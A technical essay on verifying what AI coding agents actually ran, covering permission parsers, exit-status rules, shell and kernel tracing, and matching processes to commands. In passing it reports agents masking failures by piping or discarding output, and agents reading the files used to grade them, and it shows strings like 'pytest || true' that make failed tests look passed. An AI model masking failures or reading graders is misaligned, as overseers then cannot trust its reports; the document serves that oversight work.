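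The wrapper lists need more work before a log checker can use them. Claude Code strips a wrapper when a rule for the inner command should also cover the wrapped form. It deliberately doesn't strip `npx`, and it doesn't let a general rule for `setsid` or `flock` approve whatever those wrappers run. A log checker can strip all three. If an agent claims to have run the test program Jest and the log contains `npx jest`, the checker has to strip `npx` to find the evidence.

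Claude Code's deny and allow rules can treat the same command differently. If a command begins by setting a variable, as in `MODE=full npm test`, a deny rule for `npm test` matches it, but an allow rule doesn't unless Claude Code treats that variable as safe. This makes sense for security, since missing a forbidden command is worse than asking an unnecessary question. When checking logs, a search for destructive commands that the agent didn't report should likewise match broadly, so that a person can review the doubtful cases. Matching should be narrow when deciding whether to credit the agent with running the tests, because the variable might have changed what `npm test` did.

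Permission systems and log checkers differ most in what they can do about uncertainty. A permission system works before the command runs, so when it can't parse a string, it can prompt the user or refuse the command. Either takes some time, but the command has not yet had any effects to misjudge. A log checker works afterwards, when the command has already had its effects and there may be nobody to ask.

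Suppose a checker splits strings the way Codex does and has to verify that the agent ran the tests. In the example string, it finds one call to `bash` and no `npm test`. If it treats this as proof that the tests didn't run, it may reject a true report. Searching the whole string for `npm test` could also give the wrong answer, because the match might come from a commit message. The checker should mark an unparsed command as *undetermined* until a better parser or another record shows what ran.

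A permission system also makes only one decision for the whole string, based on its strictest part. If a deny rule matches `git commit`, the whole string is denied, whatever the other six commands are. A log checker needs a separate answer for each command because the agent's report contains separate claims, and the commit may be easy to confirm even when the outcome of the deployment can't be determined.

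Even a perfect record of permissions wouldn't show which commands ran. A user who approves the example string approves all seven commands, including the three that the shell skips if `app` doesn't exist.

A refusal is stronger evidence, because if the log shows that Claude Code denied the call, none of the commands in that string ran as part of it, although the agent may have sent some of them again later. Refusals don't always involve a person, since Claude Code has had a setting since November 6 that denies any call that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the agent carry on. A log from such a session could contain many strings that never ran.

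A command may have run even if nobody approved it. Claude Code runs read-only commands without a prompt, and in one mode it skips all permission prompts. In Codex, a command that no `allow` rule covers may still have run inside the sandbox. If `npm ci` failed there, the sandbox could be the reason, because `npm ci` usually has to download packages and the default sandbox has no network access.

### ShellPlan: parsing the string only once

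All eight agents in Li's study parse a command string to decide whether to allow it, then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li found that the shell can run a command differently from how the checker interpreted it, so an approved command can have effects that the rules prohibit. Any log checker that parses the string separately from the shell that ran it has the same weakness.

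Li's proposed solution, ShellPlan, takes the place of both the permission parser and the shell. It works in three steps:

1. It compiles the string into a *plan*, a tree in which every part has a defined type. Each command in the plan has a program name, arguments, variable settings and redirections. The plan joins commands with the same four operators that Codex accepts. If the string contains anything that ShellPlan doesn't support, it hands the decision to the user and runs nothing.
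2. It checks the plan against the rules. For 20 common programs, it also has a description of which options are acceptable.
3. It executes the approved plan itself. It fills in variables and file patterns, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts each program directly through `execve`, the Linux system call for running a program. It never passes any of the text to a shell.

Take `grep -c error test.log && wc -l test.log`, which counts the lines that contain "error" and, if there are any, counts all the lines in the file. The plan is:

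```
AND
├── program: grep   arguments: -c, error, test.log
└── program: wc     arguments: -l, test.log
```

ShellPlan starts `grep`, waits for its exit status and starts `wc` only if the status is 0. Because ShellPlan both parses the string and decides whether to start `wc`, it could record that decision for each command. An ordinary harness can't, because it leaves the decision to the shell.

Li built ShellPlan for security, but one test is also relevant to its use as a record. Li connected it to Codex as an external tool, turned off Codex's own shell, and traced every program that started during 23 runs. Each program matched either an entry in the log of tool calls or one of ShellPlan's fixed safety checks.

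A record of this kind is useful only if ShellPlan runs commands as Bash would. To test that, Li took commands from 60 recorded sessions in which agents fixed bugs, 48 from submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 12 from the coding agent OpenHands. Li rebuilt the files as they were before each command and ran the command in both ShellPlan and Bash. On the SWE-bench sessions, the exit status, output and error messages matched byte for byte in all 343 comparisons.

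This perfect score covers only commands that ShellPlan accepted, under rules that allowed little more than reading files. On the same sessions, it accepted about three quarters of the read-only steps (343 of 456). It accepted none of the 108 read-only steps from OpenHands, because every command in those sessions began with `cd`, the project's directory and `&&`, and ShellPlan can't carry a change of directory from one command to the next. Across both groups, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl` accounted for 198 of the 221 rejected steps. Li suggests adding a description of `nl` and having the compiler keep track of the current directory. Tracking the directory matters more for logs like the example, which also begins with `cd`.

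A larger and more varied collection did reveal a difference from Bash. NL2Bash pairs shell commands with descriptions in English, and ShellPlan accepted 434 of the 1,523 commands that Li took from it. Of these, 407 matched exactly. Most of the others had explanations unrelated to shell behavior, such as output that exceeded a size limit or varied from run to run, but in one case ShellPlan gave the wrong result:

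```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

In Bash, `cat` reads the piped text, so the line prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gave `cat` empty input and printed `test=`. Both ran the same programs, so a list of commands would have been correct, but anyone who used it to predict Bash's output would have been wrong.

Agents can often work within these restrictions. In a separate experiment, Li gave ten models ordinary programming tasks, with nobody available to approve commands that ShellPlan rejected. The six strongest models still completed all 36 of their standard tasks. Across all ten models, ShellPlan rejected at least one command in 54 runs, and the agents completed the task in 36 of those runs, usually by rewriting the command. This suggests a developer could get clearer logs by requiring agents to send simpler strings. The restrictions had a larger effect on the four weaker models,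 which completed 18 of 40 tasks with ShellPlan and 33 without any restrictions.

ShellPlan would reject the example string at its first command, `cd app`, because it can't track directories. Even if it could, the final `&` would be a problem because a plan can't represent a background command. A plan that includes `npm test` also leaves out whatever npm then runs, as a syntax tree does.

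## What does the exit status of a chain prove about each command in it?

To find out what a log entry's single exit status proves, a reader can list every way the command string could have run and cross out those that would have returned a different status. Each of these possible *histories* records whether each simple command succeeded, failed or never ran. The status proves only what the remaining histories have in common, which includes the outcome of every command if just one history is left.

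Most shell calls that agents make combine several commands, so the exit status has to be interpreted for each command. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell as their only tool on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates work at a software firm. The median call contained four commands. More than half of the calls contained a pipe, and about half contained `&&` or `||`. The shell reported success for 92.1% of calls, but the share of individual commands that succeeded could be quite different.

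### How Bash turns many statuses into one

According to GNU, Bash returns the status of the last command when commands are separated by semicolons. For an AND-OR list, it returns the status of the last command it ran, which may not be the last one in the text. For a command followed by `&`, it returns 0 immediately.

A pipeline normally returns the status of its rightmost command, whatever the others returned. According to GNU, if the `pipefail` option is on (it is off by default), the pipeline returns 0 only if every command in it did, and otherwise returns the status of the rightmost command that failed. Putting `!` in front of a pipeline changes success to 1 and any failure to 0.

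The table works out which histories each rule leaves open. AND, OR and PIPE stand for `&&`, `||` and `|`.

| String | Histories left by status 0 | Histories left by a nonzero status |
|---|---|---|
| A ; B | 2: B succeeded, A either way | 2: B failed, A either way |
| A AND B | 1: both succeeded | 2: A failed and B never ran, or A succeeded and B failed |
| A OR B | 2: A succeeded and B never ran, or A failed and B succeeded | 1: both failed |
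| A AND B OR C | 3 | 2 |
| A PIPE B | 2: B succeeded, A either way | 2: B failed, A either way |
| A PIPE B, with pipefail | 1: both succeeded | 3: A, B or both failed |
| ! A PIPE B | 2: B failed, A either way | 2: B succeeded, A either way |
| ! A PIPE B, with pipefail | 3: A, B or both failed | 1: both succeeded |
| A & | 3: A is still running, succeeded or failed | None, because the status is always 0 |

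The AND list is the most informative form. With *n* commands it has *n* + 1 possible histories, and status 0 leaves only the one in which every command succeeded. A nonzero status leaves *n*, one for each command that could have failed and stopped the chain. A list separated by semicolons is much less informative. With ten commands it has 1,024 possible histories, and either a zero or a nonzero status leaves 512 of them.

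For "A AND B OR C", take `npm test && ./deploy.sh || ./rollback.sh`, where the last script restores the previous version. Status 0 leaves three histories:

- The tests passed and the deployment succeeded, so the rollback never ran.
- The tests passed, the deployment failed and the rollback succeeded.
- The tests failed, the deployment never ran and the rollback succeeded.

A nonzero status means that the rollback ran and failed, after either the tests or the deployment failed. Status 0 can mean that the rollback succeeded, so an agent can't cite status 0 from this chain as evidence that it deployed anything.

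Some command strings return 0 whether or not the important command succeeded. *PCM* (2026), a protocol in which agents attach evidence to the claims they send each other, gives three examples with the Python test program pytest: `pytest || true`, `pytest; true` and `pytest &`. PCM therefore accepts a claim that tests passed only if the recorded command is a single test command. An early draft checked this with shlex, a Python module that treats a `#` inside a word as the start of a comment. In `pytest -q tests/x.py#|| true`, shlex would discard `|| true`, but a shell reads the `#` as part of the file name and runs `true` when pytest fails, so the string returns 0.

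### The 54 histories of the example string

Here again is the example string, with its three independent parts:

```
cd app && npm ci && npm test | tee test.log; git add -A && git commit -m "fix"; nohup ./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1 &
```

The part that installs and tests has six possible histories. Either `cd app` failed, or it succeeded and `npm ci` failed, or both succeeded and the pipeline ran. In the last case, `npm test` and `tee` could each have succeeded or failed, which makes four combinations. The git part has three histories: `git add` failed, `git commit` failed, or both succeeded. The deployment also has three, since it may have succeeded, may have failed, or may still be running. The total is 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 histories.

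The logged status is 0. The last part of the string is a background command, so the string would have returned 0 in all 54 histories, and the status rules out none of them.

All four of the agent's claims (installation, tests, commit and deployment) are true in only two of the 54 histories. The two differ in whether `tee` saved its file. The histories aren't equally likely, since installations and commits usually work, so the report's chance of being true isn't simply 2 in 54. But the exit status of 0 gives readers no reason to change whatever they already believed about the report.

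### A string that leaves one history

Suppose the agent had sent this instead:

```
set -o pipefail; cd app && npm ci && npm test | tee test.log && git add -A && git commit -m "fix" && ./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1
```

The string now turns on `pipefail`, joins everything after that with `&&`, and runs the deployment in the foreground, so the shell waits for it. The next table adds these three changes one at a time.

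| Version | Possible histories | Left by status 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original string | 54 | 54 |
| Deployment in the foreground | 36 | 18 |
| Foreground deployment, `&&` throughout | 12 | 2 |
| Foreground deployment, `&&` throughout, `pipefail` | 9 | 1 |

Before the last change, the tests could have failed even if the status is 0, because the exit status of `tee` replaces that of `npm test`. With `pipefail`, status 0 proves that all seven commands returned 0. The order of the changes matters in practice, because `pipefail` alone would leave all 54 histories possible, and an agent that used `&&` throughout but kept the final `&` would send the entire chain to the background.

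The new string also behaves differently in that it doesn't commit or deploy after a failed test. But `git commit` returns 1 when there is nothing new to commit, so the chain would then stop before the deployment even if nothing was wrong.

When the rewritten string fails, eight histories are still possible. A reader can narrow them down with `PIPESTATUS`, a list where Bash stores the exit status of each command in the last foreground pipeline. An agent that wrote `npm test | tee test.log; echo "${PIPESTATUS[@]}"` would get `1 0` if the tests failed and `tee` succeeded. The `echo` has to come immediately after the pipeline because the next command overwrites the list. It also makes the whole string return 0, so the reader has to check the output for evidence of a failure.

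The same `echo`, placed after the whole install-and-test list, distinguishes most of the list's six possible histories. If it prints two numbers, the tests ran, and the numbers show how `npm test` and `tee` each ended. Bash counts a single command as a pipeline of one, so a single number means that the chain stopped earlier, at either `cd app` or `npm ci`.

The command string may not show whether `pipefail` was on. Weeks's *Add set -o pipefail* proposed the option for the POSIX standard, and under the wording the standard's editors accepted, the exit status depends on the setting when the pipeline starts. In Claude Code, that setting could come from outside the log entry, since Anthropic says Claude Code applies shell options it captures from the user's startup file. Someone who doesn't know the setting has to allow for what could have happened in either case.

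`pipefail` can also make a pipeline return a failure when its output is correct. In `grep error big.log | head -n 1`, `head` exits after printing one line. If `grep` is still writing, the operating system sends it a SIGPIPE signal, which normally ends it. The agent got the line it wanted, but with `pipefail` the pipeline returns a failure. In the discussion of Weeks's proposal, one of the standard's editors warned that such a pipeline can usually succeed but fail when the machine is busy.

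In March 2026, maflcko's pull request *ci* (2026) was meant to turn on `pipefail` in the Bitcoin Core project's test script because some failures were going unnoticed. But with the option on, a `grep` that harmlessly found nothing made its pipeline fail in one configuration. In another, a pipeline failed because `head -1` stopped reading after the first of two matching lines.

### `set -e` and other early exits

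Developers often begin a script with `set -e` to make it stop at the first error. GNU's *The Set Builtin* lists the failures that don't stop the script: those in the condition of an `if`, `while` or `until`; in an AND-OR list, except after the final `&&` or `||`; in a pipeline, except in the last command or with `pipefail` on; and in anything negated with `!`.

With `set -e;` in front of the example string, the shell still carries on to git and the deployment if `cd app` or `npm ci` fails, because neither command comes after the final `&&` in its list. It also carries on if the tests fail, because `tee` succeeded. Of the commands in that first part, only `tee` can stop the shell by failing. Status 0 is now consistent with 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible histories. Adding `pipefail` reduces this to 18, but the agent could still have deployed without entering `app`.

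`set -e` works better with commands separated by semicolons. In `set -eo pipefail; cd app; npm ci; npm test | tee test.log`, any failure ends the shell, as it would end an AND list. But `set -e` can stop working when the commands are in a function. Suppose an agent defines `release() { npm test; ./deploy.sh; }` and runs `set -e; release || echo "release failed"`. Bash ignores `set -e` inside the function because `release` comes before `||`, so it runs `./deploy.sh` even if the test fails. If the deployment succeeds, the function returns 0 and the failure message isn't printed.

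Substitutions escape too. Jane Street, a trading firm, had a script that fetched the list of valid mail users and sent it to the mail servers. The script began with `set -euo pipefail` and then ran a line of this form:

```
echo "($(ldap-query-for-valid-users))" > "/tmp/all-users.sexp"
```

Jane Street's *when bash scripts bite* describes a script that deployed an empty list when its query failed. `echo` had successfully printed its two parentheses, and Bash took the status of the whole command from `echo`. The counts above have the same limit. If the rewritten example had contained `git commit -m "built $(date)"`, status 0 would have been consistent with two histories, one in which `date` succeeded and one in which it failed.

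`set -e` can also stop a script when nothing is wrong. The Wooledge wiki's *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?* attributes this to the many commands that return nonzero on purpose. In one of the wiki's exercises, a script sets `i` to 0 and runs `let i++`. `let` returns 1 when its expression evaluates to 0, and `i++` evaluates to the value of `i` before the increment, so the script exits before reaching the `echo` on the next line.

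An explicit `exit` also stops the shell, with a status the agent chooses. `test -f package.json || exit 0; npm test` returns 0 if the tests passed or if there was no `package.json` and the tests never started. In the second case, a reader who applies only the semicolon rule would wrongly conclude that `npm test` succeeded.

### What the number itself can add

The exact exit status can rule out more histories than knowing only whether it is 0 or nonzero. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, Bash itself assigns 127 when it can't find a program, 126 when it finds one that it can't execute, and 128 plus the signal's number when a signal kills a command. So 141 stands for SIGPIPE (13) and 137 for SIGKILL (9), which a process can't catch or ignore.

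If the rewritten example returns 126, `deploy.sh` probably lacks execute permission, which would mean that the commit went through and the deployment never began. The status is good evidence of this but not proof, because a program that does start can also return 126, 127 or 141. For example, if a project's test program isn't installed, the shell that `npm test` starts returns 127, and `npm test` then returns 127 too. A command can also fail to start and leave an ordinary status. If Bash can't open `deploy.log` for writing, it returns a nonzero status without running the script.

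The status of a command killed by a signal differs between shells, and POSIX requires only that it be above 128. Bash adds 128 to the signal number, while Yash-rs, a newer shell, adds 384, according to its manual page *Exit status and conditionals*. An interrupted command therefore has status 130 in Bash and 386 in Yash-rs. According to the same page, a process can return only eight bits, so 1000 becomes 232 and 256 becomes 0. A test program that returns its number of failures would report success after exactly 256 of them, unless it capped the number.

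Even a reliable signal number doesn't show who sent the signal. On Linux, Claude Code can cap the memory that an agent's commands use. When they exceed the cap, the kernel kills one of them, and Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mention the cap. A message from the harness can be less reliable than an exit status. In a test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), someone interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command finished and took effect.

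For some programs, an exit status of 1 doesn't indicate an error. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and `diff` returns 1 when two files differ. Claude Code treats 1 as a valid result for `grep`, `egrep`, `fgrep`, `rg`, `find`, `diff`, `test`, `[`, `git diff` and `git grep`. It treats 1 as a failure for every other command, even when it is harmless, such as when `pgrep` finds no process or `cmp` finds a difference. A "failed" label in a Claude Code log may therefore mean only that the agent searched for something and didn't find it.

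Suppose an agent claims to have removed every use of a function called `oldName`, and the log contains `grep -rn oldName src` with status 1. That status supports the claim because `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matches. A checker that treats every nonzero status as a failure would wrongly count it against the claim. A status of 2 would not support the claim, since `grep` returns 2 for errors such as a missing `src` directory.

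In a chain joined by `&&`, the shell treats any nonzero status as failure, even when it only means that `diff` found a difference or `grep` found no match. In `diff old.txt new.txt && npm test`, the tests don't run if the files differ, so status 1 could mean that the tests failed or that they never started. In Claude Code, a harmless 1 can also affect the next command, because a change of directory carries over only after a command that exits with 0. If an agent runs `cd app && grep -q TODO server.js` and `grep` finds nothing, the agent's next command starts in the old directory.

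### When printed output helps and when it misleads

Output can rule out histories that the exit status leaves open. Suppose the example's log entry also contains a test summary in which every test passed, followed by git's line reporting a new commit. The pipeline starts only after `cd app` and `npm ci` have succeeded, so the summary is evidence that both did, and it suggests that `npm test` succeeded too. The commit line shows that both git commands worked. Six of the 54 histories remain, because `tee` may have failed to write its file while still passing the text on, and the deployment, whose output goes only to `deploy.log`, may be running, finished or failed.

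This reasoning works backwards along `&&` and stops at a semicolon. The commit line alone would show nothing about the tests.

Output can also reveal that an exit status is wrong. Lopez Perez (2025) reported that a test step for WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, always returned 0. One of its logs showed that 1,886 of 1,926 tests had succeeded, so the exit code should have been 40, the number of tests that didn't succeed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) labels a check as having exposed an error if its output visibly contradicts the task, even if the status is 0 and the agent didn't notice. It uses a separate label for checks that produced no usable result either way, so that they aren't counted as successes.

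Both agents and programs have wrongly treated a lack of output as a sign of success. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that stored a program's exit status but never checked it. The test checked only that everything in one section of the output was on an expected list, so it passed when the program crashed and printed nothing.

An agent in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, made a similar mistake. It searched for a git repository and tried to enter it:

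```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it was inside the repository and built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first visible error came 21 steps later, when `git add -A` failed because there was no repository. The study describes the `cd` as failing silently, but its exit status may have been 0. If `find` found nothing, `dirname` would have printed a single dot, meaning the current directory, and `cd .` succeeds without going anywhere. Misread output was the decisive error in 4.4% of all the failed runs.

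Agents often remove the useful output themselves. In one case from Wenhao Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms", which doesn't show whether the linter found any problems.

In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues with an outdated test command, 64 of 80 runs included a call that ran no tests, and pipes through `tail` or `head` kept Claude Code from flagging any of those calls as errors. In all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the output of the first such call still showed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Claude Haiku 5.5, however, discarded error messages with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the command. In those runs, a log reader may have neither a useful exit status nor the error message. The agents nearly always found and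 fixed the bug, so most of the masked failures led to extra calls but no lasting damage.

Searching the output for known error messages only partly solves the problem. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system that saves money by giving coding agents advice learned from earlier tasks, had learned to recommend running tests with `python -m pytest` in an environment that had no pytest. All 57 runs that tried it failed. The system treated any use of the command as confirmation of the advice, even when the command failed. It counted a run against the advice only if the output contained phrases such as `ModuleNotFoundError`, but Python had printed "No module named pytest". The system dropped the advice only after an agent tried to import pytest directly and got the same failure in the expected wording.

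The *AGENTS.md* file for systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, addresses the problem by forbidding coding agents to pipe the output of build or test commands, including to `head` or `tail`. In other pipelines it bans `grep -q`, which stops reading at the first match and can cause a SIGPIPE. The file is short because its maintainers accept a rule only after seeing an agent make the mistake.

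## How can each command be recorded as it runs?

The exit status of the example string ruled out none of its 54 possible histories, and the printed output could rule out some only because npm and git happen to print useful lines. A record made while the commands run can rule out many more. A developer can make this record in the shell, which decides what to run next, or in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which starts every program and opens every file. The shell's record follows the text the agent wrote, while the kernel's record shows what the programs did.

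### Tracing inside the shell

Bash has a built-in trace. After `set -x`, according to GNU, it prints each simple command after expansion and before execution. If `cd app` works and `npm ci` fails, the trace of the example string is:

```
+ cd app
+ npm ci
+ git add -A
+ git commit -m fix
+ nohup ./deploy.sh
```

The trace has no lines for `npm test` or `tee`, so the shell skipped them, which can only mean that `npm ci` failed. The `git commit` line shows that `git add` succeeded. Six of the 54 possible histories remain, because the commit may have succeeded or failed and the deployment may be running, finished or failed. If all seven commands had appeared, 24 histories would remain. A line shows only that the shell reached a command, not how the command ended. Even a misspelled program name gets a line.

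The trace shows each command's arguments after the shell has expanded variables and file patterns. For the Steam updater, it would have shown `rm -rf` followed by the names of the machine's top-level directories. The trace leaves out redirections, so `deploy.log` doesn't appear above.

Each line starts with a prefix, which is a plus sign and a space unless the user sets the variable `PS4`. Bash expands the prefix again for every line, so it can include variables, and GNU's *Bash Variables* lists several useful ones:

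```
exec 9>> "$TRACE_FILE"
BASH_XTRACEFD=9
PS4='+ $EPOCHREALTIME $BASHPID '
set -x
```

The first two lines send the trace to a separate file. Otherwise it goes to standard error, where it mixes with error messages and can end up in text piped from one program to another. `EPOCHREALTIME` adds the time in seconds, to six decimal places, and `BASHPID` adds the process ID of the Bash process that printed the line.

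The documentation for Oils, a newer shell that can run most Bash scripts, lists what `set -x` omits. The trace doesn't distinguish builtins from functions and programs, and it doesn't include exit statuses or the times when processes start and stop. When several processes print at once, their lines can run together. Oils has its own, fuller trace. For `ls | grep OOPS | wc -l`, it gives each of the three processes a number and reports their exit statuses as 0, 1 and 0.

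A Bash user can get some of this from the *DEBUG trap*, a command that, according to GNU's *trap.def*, Bash runs before every simple command and before some others. Inside the trap, the variable `BASH_COMMAND` holds the text of the command that is about to run, and `PIPESTATUS` still holds the statuses of the previous foreground pipeline:

```
trap 'echo "${PIPESTATUS[*]} : $BASH_COMMAND" >&9' DEBUG
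```

If the tests in the example fail and `tee` succeeds, the line for the next command is `1 0 : git add -A`. The text in `BASH_COMMAND` includes redirections, but Bash hasn't expanded it yet, so the trap complements the trace. Functions, subshells and command substitutions don't inherit the trap unless the user adds `set -T`.

Putting `BASH_COMMAND` in the trace prefix can mislabel some lines. Levit (2023), in *[PATCH] consistent BASH_COMMAND, DEBUG trap, xtrace order*, reported that Bash updates `BASH_COMMAND` before printing the trace line for simple commands, but after printing it for `for`, `select` and `case`. When Levit used this prefix, Bash labeled the start of a loop with the previous command, `set -x`. A log checker that reads the label would attach the line to the wrong part of the syntax tree.

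Neither method follows a program once it has started, so `npm test` is recorded as one line, whatever it runs. Bash scripts can be an exception, because any Bash that the agent's commands start will also trace itself if the harness exports `SHELLOPTS` while tracing is on. Other shells normally ignore `SHELLOPTS`, including dash, which is often the `sh` that npm uses to run a project's test entry.

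Printing a line per command takes little time, but the log then stores any passwords or access tokens in the expanded arguments.

### A harness that runs each part itself

A harness can also parse the command string itself instead of leaving that to the shell. It sends `cd app` alone, stores the exit status, and sends `npm ci` only if that status is 0. Each simple command then has its own entry with its output and times, and the entry for a skipped command gives the reason it was skipped.

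The harness has to send all the parts to the same shell session, because a `cd` in one shell has no effect on the next. It has to send a pipeline as one unit, since `npm test` and `tee` run at the same time, and then read `PIPESTATUS`. To handle loops and functions, it has to reproduce more of Bash, and any mistake, such as ShellPlan's with piped input, changes what the agent's command does.

Some developers have built the recording into the shell. gbash's *Tracing and Logging* describes a shell runtime that returns a list of structured events with each result, including file changes and refused actions. Tracing is off by default. For agents, the document recommends a mode that replaces common kinds of passwords and tokens with a marker, but it warns that captured output can still contain secrets. bashkit's *trace.rs* describes another runtime with the same three options: no tracing, redacted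 tracing and raw tracing.

### Recording in the kernel

A program has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file (`openat`), run another program (`execve`) or open a network connection (`connect`). Someone who records these calls can see what `npm test` and `deploy.sh` do, however many other programs they start.

Builtins are harder to see at this level because a list of started programs has no entry for `cd app`. The shell makes a `chdir` system call to change its directory, but a recorder shows this only if it is set to keep such calls.

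The simplest tool is strace, which traces system calls and signals (*strace(1)*). With `-f`, it also follows child processes. It prints each call with its arguments and result, and can print a line when a process exits.

strace is slow. Slides from FOSDEM (2020), a conference on open-source software, explain that it stops the traced process twice at every system call, even when the user wants to see only one kind of call. In the slides' example, building the Linux kernel took 12 minutes 27 seconds normally and 24 minutes 54 seconds under strace, which was displaying only `connect` calls. A delay like this can change the events that strace is meant to record. Tests that normally finish in 40 seconds might not finish under `timeout 60`.

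*Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019) describes an option that reduces the number of stops by having the kernel select the relevant calls. The option always traces all child processes, which suits this purpose. It can't attach to a process that is already running, so a harness has to start its shell under strace to use it.

The Linux kernel's *audit system* produces a record for each system call that matches a set of rules, and a background program called auditd saves the records. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used it to observe Codex in a small virtual machine. Their rules covered the agent's user account and every process the agent started. To keep the log manageable, they left out frequent calls that don't name a file, program or host, such as reads from an already open file.

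In one of the researchers' runs, the agent wrote a short program that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The agent's log recorded the program as a single action, while the system record included its 35 connections to Crossref. The system record also includes file reads, although they change nothing. The researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests, and in six of those combinations the agent had read the files used to grade it.

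Bühler and colleagues also timed 12 tasks, with ten runs under observation and ten without for each, and found no significant difference, but the runs varied so much that the comparison could have detected only a large slowdown. Nine of the comparisons used the audit system, and three used Falco, a security monitor based on eBPF. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving audit records from the kernel to ordinary programs takes time, and that event loss has been enough of a problem for others to design systems to address it. A command whose record is lost looks the same as one that never ran.

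*eBPF* lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel and attach them to events such as the start of a process. Cui and colleagues explain that a part of the kernel called the verifier first analyzes each program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will stay within bounds and use memory safely. An eBPF program can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel and pass on only records about the agent's processes. eBPF has the lowest overhead of these methods for its level of detail, but installing it requires administrator rights.

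Where none of these is available, a monitor can ask the operating system for a list of running processes at regular intervals. Wong and Chen (2026) tested this in *ExecWeave* with processes that ran for about 16 milliseconds. Checking every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and checking every half second caught none. In separate tests on three programs that wrote files and started other processes, their monitor increased the running time by 62%, 85% and 409%. A quick `git add` could easily fall between two checks, so a command's absence from the list doesn't prove that it didn't run.

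Kernel recording covers only the machine it runs on. If `deploy.sh` uploads a build to a server, the record shows the connection but not what the server did with the upload.

### Matching processes to the syntax tree

The shell and kernel records answer different questions about a command such as `npm test`:

| Question | Shell trace | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the string is this? | Usually clear from the text | Not recorded |
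| Did the program start? | Not recorded, since Bash prints the line beforehand | Yes, from a successful `execve` call |
| How did it end? | Only with a DEBUG trap or `PIPESTATUS` | Yes, from the process's exit |
| What did it start in turn? | Not recorded | Yes |
| Which files did it open? | Not recorded | Yes |

To join them, a checker has to assign each process to a simple command in the syntax tree. Take `npm test | tee test.log`, and suppose that the project's test entry is `jest --ci`, which starts the test program Jest. The kernel record might contain these processes, each shown under the process that created it:

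```
4100 bash
├── 4107 npm test
│   └── 4115 sh -c "jest --ci"
│       └── 4116 jest --ci
│           ├── 4121 test worker
│           └── 4122 test worker
└── 4108 tee test.log
```

The checker can match them in four steps.

1. It takes the direct children of the shell that ran the string, 4107 and 4108, because Bash creates one process for each part of this pipeline.
2. It compares their arguments with the words in the tree, after expansion. `tee test.log` matches exactly. `npm` needs more care because it is a script that another program, Node.js, runs. Bash calls `execve` with `npm test`, and moments later the same process is running `node /usr/bin/npm test`. A recorder that keeps every `execve` call has the exact match, while one that reads only the current command line finds `node`.
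3. If two commands have the same arguments, it uses their order. In `npm test; npm test`, the process created first belongs to the first command.
4. It assigns all the descendants of a matched process to the same command.

In the tree, the simple command `npm test` now accounts for five processes and `tee test.log` for one. If process 4107 exited with 1 and process 4108 with 0, the tests failed and `tee`'s exit status hid the failure. The record can also show that a test command runs no tests. If the project's test entry were `echo ok`, the branch would end at `sh -c "echo ok"`, with no test program below it.

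The shell trace can make some of these matches exact. For a pipeline, Bash creates each process before it prints the trace line, and the program then runs in that process under the same process ID. With `BASHPID` in the trace prefix, the `npm test` line therefore shows 4107, the same ID as in the kernel record. For an ordinary foreground command such as `npm ci`, Bash prints the line before it creates the process, so the line shows the main shell's ID and the checker has to match by parent, arguments and order. In a loop, one `rm` in the tree may match dozens of processes, and the trace has a line for each with the expanded file name.

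Commands in parentheses run as children of a subshell, which adds a level to the process tree. Some wrappers also add a level. `timeout` stays running and starts the inner command as a child, but `nohup` replaces itself with the program it runs and keeps the same process number. A matcher therefore needs the list of wrappers that the parser used.

Matching is riskier without the parent process. Wong and Chen's system compares the command an agent declares with the processes that start soon afterwards. By default it searches for up to three seconds, stopping sooner if the tool call returns a result or the agent declares another command. If exactly one process matches by program name or arguments, the system links it to the tool call and marks the link as inferred. If several match, it makes no link.

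In Wong and Chen's tests, this rule correctly made no match when there were several candidates. But when the researchers removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, the system linked that one instead. A much simpler rule, which compared only the program's path, did equally well on the same tests. Missing records are therefore a more serious problem than crude matching. The system also skips strings containing shell operators it recognizes, so a parser must split compound commands first.

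A process that matches nothing in the tree could come from another program on the machine, or from an agent action that the harness didn't log. *LEDGER* (2026), a system that links agents' claims to evidence, collects events through Codex's *hooks*, which run a developer's code at set points in a session. It also keeps the full session transcript, because the hooks may miss some of the ways the agent can use a tool.

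### Comparing files before and after

A harness can also list the project's files before and after each string, along with a *hash* of each file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Comparing the lists shows which files appeared, changed or disappeared. After the example string, the comparison might show a new `test.log`, a `node_modules` directory full of npm packages, and new files in git's own directory. This is direct evidence of results, which an exit status or a list of processes doesn't provide.

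Comparing the state at two moments can't show which command made a change. `tee` probably wrote `test.log`, but one of the tests might have written a file with that name. The developer or a background command from an earlier log entry might also have changed files in the meantime. A new `deploy.log` doesn't show that `deploy.sh` ran, because the shell creates the log file for the redirection before it starts `nohup`. An empty `deploy.log` can therefore exist even if there is no `deploy.sh`.

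The comparison also misses anything that left no difference, such as a program creating and deleting a temporary file or reading a secret. Using git as a shortcut misses committed changes too, since `git status` reports no changes after a commit that included everything.

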